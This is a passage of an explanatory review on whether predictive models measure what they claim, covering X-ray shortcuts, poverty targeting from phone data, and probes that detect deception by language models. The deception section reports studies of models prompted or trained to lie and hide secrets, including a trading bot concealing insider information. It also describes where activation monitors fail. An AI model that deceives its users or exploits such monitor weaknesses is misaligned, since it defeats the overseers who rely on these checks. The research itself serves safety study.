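Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on both NIH X-rays and edited versions of them. The table shows the AUCs on PadChest for this network and for one trained only on real NIH images.

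| Finding | Real images only | Real and edited images | Ark+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.927 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.869 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.939 |
| Pneumonia | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.877 |
| Hernia | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Mass | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.932 |

The edited images helped with five of the six findings, but the gains were small except for hernia. Ark+, which had trained on far more data, did better on five of the six despite its shortcuts. The comparison can't separate the effect of removing a shortcut from that of having more training images. Because each edited image gained only one disease, the new network tended to miss a second disease when a patient had two.

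All of these methods depend on someone finding the shortcut first. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found clear evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores showed no such evidence in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, and a saliency map could highlight the correct region even if the network was using the wrong feature within it. Saliency maps also may not help much in detecting errors at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a measure based on the maps had a median of 1.60 at the original hospital and 1.59 at an outside one, although it differed for several individual diseases.

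### Missing signs and neglected signs

If Hill and his colleagues could remove every cue to clinic, sex and background from the knee X-rays, we would expect the AUC for beans to fall to about 0.5. That would be a success, because the X-rays contain no other information about beans. A pneumonia network should keep a useful AUC after the same cues are removed from chest X-rays, because the signs in the lungs remain.

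So a better network or a larger sample from the same clinics wouldn't help detect diet. Someone who thinks they've found a new sign in an X-ray needs evidence from outside the model, such as a biological explanation that makes further predictions, or the same result in patients whose clinic and background have no connection with the outcome. Bean consumption could also serve as a control. If a network can predict it from a set of X-rays, a similar score for something more plausible from the same X-rays isn't good evidence of a discovery.

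Better data can help models that detect pneumonia and COVID-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend collecting data from both infected and uninfected patients at every participating hospital, having clinicians help identify misleading cues, and auditing a model before using it elsewhere. Janizek says that changing the data mattered much more than changing the network's design.

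Many medical predictions fall between these cases. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, published in September 2026, used an X-ray of a patient's other knee to predict whether that knee would need replacing within five years. The AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.675 for predictions from the routine clinical record. Blacking out the joint lowered the AUC only to 0.800, even though joint damage is an obvious reason for surgery. Blanking out leftover markings made almost no difference.

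The bones and soft tissue around the joint may contain real information about arthritis. They could also reveal a patient's age, sex or weight, which affect whether a surgeon operates. A hospital forecasting demand for operations may not mind which of these the model uses, but a doctor deciding whether a patient's knee is getting worse needs to know. A patient with a badly damaged joint could get a low score just because they don't resemble the people surgeons usually operate on.

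## Poverty from phone records: when a correlation may be enough

Using phone records to direct emergency aid is probably the strongest case for predicting a construct from indirect data. A government handing out aid has to rank people, but like a hospital forecasting demand for knee operations, it may not need to know why its predictions work. In many low-income countries, people work informally or grow their own food, so the state has no record of what they earn and little else to rank them by. But most households have a phone, and phone companies keep records. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists projects that used these records to map poverty in Rwanda, Afghanistan, Guatemala and Bangladesh, and to help direct aid in Togo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

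### Building a model in Rwanda

*Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) used records from Rwanda's largest phone network. Such records typically show who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, but not what anyone said.

The researchers phoned a random sample of subscribers and asked 856 of them about their possessions, their housing and other signs of wealth. They combined several answers into a wealth index, which became the label for training the model. With each person's consent, they matched the answers to that person's phone records. Software then turned the records into several thousand features, such as how much people called, when they called, how their contacts were connected and how far they travelled. The model, a regularized regression, discarded features that didn't help predict the index.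 The researchers then used it to estimate the wealth of the other 1.5 million subscribers.

In cross-validation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the wealth index, which corresponds to about 46% of its variance. The AUC was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter of the sample and 0.72 for the poorest 5%.

The researchers also compared average predicted wealth in each of Rwanda's 30 districts with a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation was 0.92, much higher than for individuals, partly because individual errors cancel out in an average. Differences between town and country also account for some of the correlation, although a correlation remained within each. The government survey used the same kind of wealth index, so the agreement doesn't resolve Mussgnug's objection that such an index may miss the aspects of poverty that matter for policy.

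Still, the phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a national household survey typically costs over $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. Predictions from 2009 phone records also matched the 2010 government survey better than the previous survey, from 2007, did.

### Whom the model missed in Togo

In April 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, Togo's government launched Novissi, an aid programme that paid people roughly $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth. The programme first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Later that year, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, but could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered.

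Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe their method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used a wealth map, which other software had produced from satellite images, to choose the cantons. To rank individuals, they surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and trained a model on their phone records, much as in Rwanda. They then used the survey to estimate what share of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They also simulated a nationwide programme, using an earlier survey conducted in people's homes.

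| Who gets paid first | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| People the phone model ranks as poorest | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| People chosen at random | 70% | 71% |
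| Households with the fewest assets | 70% | 46% |
| Poorest households by a ten-question scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Poorest households by a proxy means test | No data | 37% |

The last three methods need a register with facts about every household, which Togo didn't have. A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to collect, such as what it owns.

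Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced these errors by 4–21% compared with geographic targeting, and increased them by 9–35% compared with methods that need a register. These percentages are relative, so a fall from 67% to 53% is a 21% reduction, and a rise from 37% to 50% is a 35% increase.

The phone model misses over half of the poor, but if the government had rejected it, the alternative would have been a method that missed more. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the rural programme, 290 of whom count as poor, and enough money for 290 payments. The phone model would reach 136 of the poor, and the best geographic method would reach 113. The phone model's other 154 payments wouldn't all be wasted, because 76% of the people surveyed were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

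The case for phone records is much weaker nationwide. The phone model missed only slightly fewer people than the canton map, and slightly more than a rule that paid farm workers first, which requires just one fact about each person. A proxy means test would have done much better than any of these. Its 37% is somewhat optimistic, since Aiken and colleagues fitted the formula to the same survey they tested it on, and such formulas become less accurate with age. Even so, a country with a recent register would have little reason to use phone records instead.

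*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone data identified extremely poor households in Afghanistan nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth did. Combining phone data with the survey measures worked better than using either alone.

### What the Togo model predicted

The rural results depend on a weak label. Recording everything a household consumes wasn't feasible by phone, so Aiken and colleagues used the output of a proxy means test, which is itself a predictive model, as the "true" level of poverty for the phone model to predict.

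Nationally, the formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption. A version the researchers fitted to rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there, equivalent to a correlation of 0.41. The phone model's predictions also correlated with the formula's output at 0.41. If the national formula did no better in rural areas than the rural version, and phone records contained no information about consumption beyond what the formula captured, the predictions would correlate with rural consumption at only 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17.

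The real figure may be higher. The correlation was 0.46 in the nationwide survey, where Aiken and colleagues could train the model on consumption itself. But that sample included towns, and poverty is easier to predict when people differ more.

Much of the phone model's information was about location. The model reached a correlation of 0.35 with the formula using only the number and share of calls people made in each prefecture, compared with 0.41 using all its inputs. The formula included the prefecture where a household lived, so some of this correlation arose because both used location. That can't explain why the phone model did better than prefecture targeting, because prefecture targeting had the same advantage.

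### Old data, missing phones and other countries

Aiken and colleagues tested how quickly the model would go out of date by training it on the 2018–19 survey and using it to predict poverty in 2020. Precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The up-to-date model's lead over prefecture targeting was only 8 points, so the old one would have had little advantage left. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the surveys, since the first was done in person nationwide and the second by phone in poor cantons. When the phone records were old too, 21% of the people surveyed had no score, because their numbers hadn't been on the network in 2019.

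A government can retrain the model with a new survey, and the Rwandan figures suggest that this needn't cost much. But the Togo evaluation covers a single emergency, with a survey completed just before the payments began. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, cites the evaluation as evidence that phone data can help in crises where other data are incomplete or outdated. The evaluation is much weaker evidence that a government could run a permanent welfare system on phone data.

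The comparison leaves out people without phones. That was fair for Novissi, which paid through phones and couldn't have paid them however it chose recipients, but it wouldn't be fair for a programme that handed out cash in person. In the 2018–19 survey, only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person per day, against $2.56 for those that gave one. Aiken and colleagues found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that check also covered only people with phones.

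Satellite maps often use a model trained in another country. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the usual approach, in which researchers train a model where they have survey data and apply it where they have none. The map of Togo's cantons came from a model trained on surveys in neighbouring countries. Its estimates correlated at 0.57 with average consumption in the cantons. The map did fairly well in the nationwide simulation but was barely better than chance in the rural programme. The researchers had already used it to select the 100 poorest cantons for that programme, so its estimates differed little among them. We therefore can't attribute the poor result to the change of country alone.

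A phone model would probably transfer less well, because the share of calls someone makes in a particular Togolese prefecture has no equivalent in Ghana. Even within Togo, the model's accuracy varied between regions, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

### Changing behaviour to get paid

Once people know a model is used to decide who gets money, they have a reason to change the behaviour it relies on. This already happens with phone-based loans. In one case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender's model approved borrowers, then took $30,000 in one day.

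Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe this case in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They studied the problem in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones. In some weeks, it paid them to change one behaviour, such as receiving more calls, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. It was easy to send more texts, for example, but very hard to change the average length of calls.

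In later weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it "guessed" from a participant's phone use that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. Some participants saw only the offer, and others also saw the formula. For income, the standard formula added money for outgoing calls and incoming texts and subtracted it for outgoing texts.

Across all the characteristics, the standard formulas' typical error was 23% larger when participants could see the formulas than when they were hidden. The researchers also built formulas that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour. When participants could see these, the error was only 9.3% larger than that of the hidden standard formulas.

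The evidence is weaker for income alone. Showing participants the standard income formula raised its error by only about 4%, well within the margin of uncertainty. Some of the other characteristics were about phone use itself, such as how many texts people had sent at the start of the study, and may be easier to fake. The participants were also trying to look rich or clever, whereas someone applying for aid would want to look poor. Looking poor might be as easy as using the phone less, although participants seemed to respond less to penalties for a behaviour than to rewards for it.

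Retraining is the usual remedy, but it can fail when people keep adapting. In one simulation, a standard formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining it on their new behaviour reduced the error in use to about 1,500, but after the next round it was back above 4,200. Each new formula looked good on the data used to train it. A formula designed to account for people's responses had an error of about 7 both before and after they responded.

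Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers in that example to show how large the effect could be. In simulations with the Kenyan data, retraining performed almost as well as their method after about four rounds, then got worse again, though only slightly for income. The example still illustrates a general weakness of held-out tests. The people in the test data had no reason to change their behaviour, because nobody was using the model to make decisions yet. Using the model creates a context gap that didn't exist when developers tested it.

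### When a ranking is enough

The general defence of such models is that a decision needing only a ranking doesn't need an explanation. American insurers rely on a similar argument when they use credit scores to set premiums. According to Engelmann and Nissenbaum, insurers reason that someone's financial behaviour predicts how safely they drive or how well they look after their home.

An insurer has a better argument than Togo's government in one respect, because it has almost no label gap. It wants to know how much it will pay in claims, and its own records contain that figure. Togo's government wanted to find poor people, but its model predicted the output of a formula.

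But the practice can be unfair even if the predictions are accurate. A careful driver who loses a job, and whose credit score then falls, may have to pay more and can't fix that by driving better. A stronger correlation would make premiums more accurate on average, but it wouldn't help that driver. California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Hawaii bar insurers from asking for credit reports, according to a newspaper article that Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite.

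The defence also fails if someone uses the ranking as a measurement. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) write that a model's opacity may not matter when prediction is the goal, but matters when researchers use its output in further analysis. Suppose Togo used its phone model to find out whether the aid had reduced poverty. People who received money might spend some of it on calls, which could raise the model's estimate of their wealth even if they were still short of food. Dell and Rambachan recommend checking predictions against explicit, observable criteria, such as a random sample measured directly, rather than arguing informally that a proxy is reasonable.

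### Whether the data need a reason

The phone-records study meets a loose version of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's demand that developers state their conceptual assumptions first. Calls cost money, and Blumenstock and colleagues explained in advance that phone data reflect people's spending, travel and social networks. The University of Washington's information school (UW iSchool, 2016) describes a more specific link called "flashing", in which a poorer person calls a richer friend and hangs up so that the friend will call back and pay. These are much better reasons to expect a connection between phone use and poverty than anyone has to expect one between knee X-rays and eating beans.

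A strict version would require a reason for every feature, and the researchers didn't have one. One of the Rwanda team said they had tried not to assume which features would be useful. This seems to have helped. In Rwanda, a small set of hand-designed features did significantly worse than the automatic selection. In Togo, selecting people by the most obvious feature, spending on calls and texts, missed 68% of the poor in the rural programme, compared with 53% for the full model. Requiring a reason for each feature could have meant that aid reached fewer of the people who needed it.

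A good reason for using a feature doesn't protect it from manipulation either. In an earlier version of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. A television is directly relevant to wealth, but it is easy to hide from an interviewer.

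Knowing why a correlation holds is most useful for predicting when it will break. If a phone company made calls free, people would have no need to flash their friends, and the model would lose that sign of poverty although nobody had become richer. Someone who knew about flashing could predict this, while someone who knew only the correlation would find out from the next survey, possibly after a round of payments had gone to the wrong people. Continuing to collect data can partly make up for the lack of a theory.

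The defence holds under fairly demanding conditions. Developers need recent data on the outcome that matters, or a close measure of it, for a sample of the people the decision will affect. The model must do better than the available alternatives when the comparison includes people it can't score. Those affected must have little opportunity to game the model, or the developers must have tested what happens when they try. Whoever uses the ranking must use it only for the decision it was tested for, and that decision must also be fair on other grounds.

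Togo met most of these conditions in late 2020. It had a new survey, no register and an emergency that gave people little time to learn how the model worked. The weakest point was the label, which explained little of the variation in rural consumption. Had the government used the same model for years, the survey would have become outdated and applicants would have had time to learn which phone habits qualified them for aid.

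## Deception from a language model's internal activity

The label was the weakest part of the phone model in Togo, and it is also the weakest part of most attempts to detect deception by language models. AI developers want to know when a model is deceiving someone, even if its written reply doesn't show it. One approach is to examine the numbers the model computes while producing its reply. These are a much more plausible input than photo colours or knee X-rays because the reply depends on them, so a plan to deceive should leave some trace there. But deception involves intent, and researchers usually train detectors on labels that record something simpler, such as whether a statement is false or whether the model was told to lie.

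### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the token and the text before it. To build a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. This training doesn't change the language model.

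A linear probe is the simplest common type. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the formula for one that detects deception:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones. An even simpler method uses the average activations of the deceptive examples minus those of the honest ones as the weights. To score a new reply, researchers apply the weights to its activations, often average the result over all its tokens, and compare it with a cut-off.

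Activations also carry information about the topic, the instructions and the format of the text. If every deceptive example includes an instruction to lie and no honest example does, a probe that detects only the instruction will get a perfect score.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement alone doesn't meet this definition, because the model may simply be mistaken. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A probe that recognizes only falsehood could miss such deception.

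### Early probes for truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on a subject they had left out of training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than linear probes. They were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, depending on the layer.

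Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so ignoring "not" doesn't fully explain the errors. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

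The test on a new subject was stricter than an ordinary held-out test, but it missed this problem because nearly all the statements were affirmative. Later researchers dealt with negation by training truth probes on both affirmative and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is fairly clear, and most of those are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. On such data, a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do just as well as one that detected truth. Distinguishing the two requires statements that are true but not commonly believed, and often nobody can label those with confidence.

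Doing without labels didn't solve the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed training a probe on pairs of statements, x⁺ and its negation x⁻, by minimizing

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where p is the probe's output. The first term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, a probe on the last layer met both requirements by giving affirmative statements 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to recognize negation, and its accuracy was 55%.

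### From truth to deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception, using a model instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026). In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information.

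According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built one of their training sets by placing the same true scientific facts after both instructions, so the examples labelled deceptive contained no lies. They left out the end of each fact, so the activations might reflect what the model was preparing to say, but the text differed only in the instruction.

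The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method scores each reply by the average of its token scores, but the code set the cut-off using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share caught fell to 73.2%. The corrected cut-off must be stricter, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

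Good results on new topics can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers (an AUC of 1). The paper warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template, because the prompts elicited lies in the same way on every topic.

### Why clear examples are hard to find

A better test would use unmistakably deceptive replies. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue, for three reasons, that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

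First, apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary details such as what the other party seems to believe, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

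Second, the model may be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent, and the US president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture before assuring the president that all was well. MASK would count that as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues also asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. Three of them judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, but the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

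Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise, whereas telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked with the MASK characters. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, its false claim to be Qwen was sincere. Here, a model "believes" something if treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does.

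Even when a model gives a wrong answer on purpose, it can be unclear whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers wrote a biology question in which the user admits to a harmful purpose and demands a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plans. Successful deception would have required hiding this from the user, so the model may instead have been combining a refusal with the instruction to give one letter.

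Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still need to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. A stated intent to deceive is usually clear evidence, but every example would then contain such a statement, so a probe could learn to detect the statement rather than the deception. Or they could train probes on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet test whether this works.

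They also caution that activations may not always be a good place to look for deception. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal feature that represents this tactic, because its search finds each move separately. Deception could similarly arise in many ways that share no signal, in which case even perfect labels wouldn't produce a general detector.

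### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to get better labels by training models to hold a secret and deny it. Some existing models of this kind may not be lying, because a model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat it with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

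The researchers trained 13 new secret-keeping models on two versions of Qwen. One treats its user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies whose chain of thought mentioned the secret. They also checked that the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model chose the feminine form of the verb. On such tasks, models with a gender secret behaved as intended 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Even a perfect model would have scored below 100%, because some of the tasks didn't require the secret.

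Cooney and colleagues compared several detectors on these models and on ordinary models whose prompts told or encouraged them to lie. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another was a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?". A third measures how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions, without using activations. The table shows medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

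| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes look worse by balanced accuracy than by AUC, partly because the researchers set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best cut-off, but only about 0.54 at a cut-off with 1% false alarms. The probes scored lies higher than honest replies more often than not, but rarely high enough to pass the cut-off.

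Training wasn't the only cause of the drop, because the Goldowsky-Dill probe was already close to chance when Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its later decline.

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model, because the researchers had kept only the replies whose chain of thought revealed the secret. They acknowledge some circularity, since the test can include only lies that someone can detect in another way.

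All four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlations between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies.

### What the probes respond to

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the cues that probes use instead of truth. They had three models answer questions as 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and as an ordinary assistant. Most of the eight existing probes separated the false answers from the true ones well. But the persona prompt always came with a false answer, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt and retested the probes.

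They also built three sets of questions that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, so the model was more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.
- In the belief test, the model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "[11]" or "(13)".

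The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, the probe usually ranked the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Short role-plays (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
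| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A possible defence of the low scores under a shared persona prompt is that the probe may be following the character's beliefs. A flat-earther who said that the Earth is round would be lying, so the probe would flag that statement. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the ordinary assistant's view as a lie, because a false answer can mislead users whatever the reason for it. Smith and colleagues would question whether role-play is deception.

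The bracket results can't be defended this way. All the older probes in the table usually ranked "(13)" as a more dishonest answer to 7 + 6 than "[11]", though nobody would call it that. They had learned to classify disobedience as dishonesty, a clear failure of discriminant validity. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt did worst on this test, even though the prompt could not serve as a cue in its training data.

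The new probe is also linear, but its training data included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so obedient answers were no longer always true. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are therefore unsurprising. The persona questions are a more independent check, although the true answer disobeys the prompt there too. The probe scored at least 0.900 on them in all three models. This large improvement came from better training examples alone, as the input and the type of classifier stayed the same. More variety doesn't always help, though. When Cooney and colleagues tried another team's more varied training data, their median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

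A probe can pass these tests and still rely on other cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so it was responding to some other cue. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

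Researchers can run such checks easily because they can put the same answer after different instructions, or different answers after the same instruction, whereas a depression researcher can't change a person's diagnosis and keep everything else the same. They can't as easily make a model intend to deceive. The new probe is better at detecting statements that the ordinary assistant would consider false, but a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request may not be deceiving anyone.

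### How developers rate these tools

Developers have growing reasons to want detectors that read activations. Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their chains of thought less informative. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

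Some researchers expect larger probes to help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. It tests designs that use more of the activations, including a small transformer that combines six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. Cooney and colleagues also recommend looking beyond a single layer. A larger probe can detect fainter signals of deception, but also fainter cues to the prompt, so it needs good labels at least as much as a small one does.

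How good a probe must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they could be one auditing tool among several. They consider the first far out of reach and the second plausible. Suppose a model writes 100,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe catches 73% of those while flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 73 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. But people who read all 1,072 flagged replies would find 73 deceptive ones, compared with about one if they read 1,072 replies at random. They would find far fewer if the lies were like those of the trained models, which the Goldowsky-Dill probe barely detected at its usual cut-off.

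## A statistical test for whether a model predicts the wrong thing

The depression model that Kelley and colleagues trained on tweets predicted anxiety at least as well as it predicted depression, but they had no fixed rule for when such a result should count against a model. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes such a rule for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

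The tester first chooses two kinds of outcome. Permissible proxies reasonably measure what the model is meant to predict, as grades do for success at law school. An impermissible proxy is something the model shouldn't be predicting, such as race, or chronic pain if the model is meant to predict depression. The model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. Coston compares the two because some overlap is usually unavoidable, as with depression and chronic pain, and it would be hard to set an acceptable amount in advance.

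### How the test works

Call the impermissible proxy Ỹ and the permissible ones Y₁ to Y_M, and let L be the loss, the size of the model's error on one person. Coston says that a model has "loss discriminance" if

E[L_Ỹ] > E[L_Yⱼ] for every j from 1 to M

In other words, the model's average error on the impermissible proxy is larger than its average error on each permissible one. The test starts from the opposite assumption and passes a model only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. It has five steps:

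1. Set aside two groups of people whom the model hasn't trained on, one for calibration and one for evaluation.
2. In the calibration group, fit a separate curve for each outcome, P(Y = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(As + B)), which turns the model's score s into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
3. In the evaluation group, calculate each person's loss on each outcome. One common choice is log loss, −ln of the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened.
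4. If there are several permissible proxies, rank each person's losses from smallest to largest and average the ranks of the impermissible one. If there is only one, subtract its loss from the impermissible loss for each person and apply a standard test to the differences (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test).
5. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if the outcomes were interchangeable. The model passes if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

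The second step matters because a score meant for one outcome can seem worse at predicting another than it is. In Coston's law school data, 93% of applicants are white. A model trained to predict above-average grades gives many of them scores near 50%, which are poor estimates of the probability that they are white. Even if the model ranked every white applicant above everyone else, its loss on race would be large. Recalibration converts the scores into estimates of the probability that an applicant is white, so that the loss reflects how much information about race the scores contain.

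### An example with three outcomes

Suppose we test a depression model on five people. The permissible proxies are a clinician's diagnosis and a questionnaire result above the cut-off, and the impermissible proxy is chronic pain. Half of the population has each one. The model gives person A a high score, and the three curves convert it to an 83.2% chance of a diagnosis, a 76.9% chance of a high questionnaire result and a 59.9% chance of chronic pain. A has the first two but no chronic pain, so A's losses are −ln 0.832 ≈ 0.18, −ln 0.769 ≈ 0.26 and −ln(1 − 0.599) ≈ 0.91.

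| Person | Loss on diagnosis | Loss on questionnaire | Loss on chronic pain | Rank of chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 3 |
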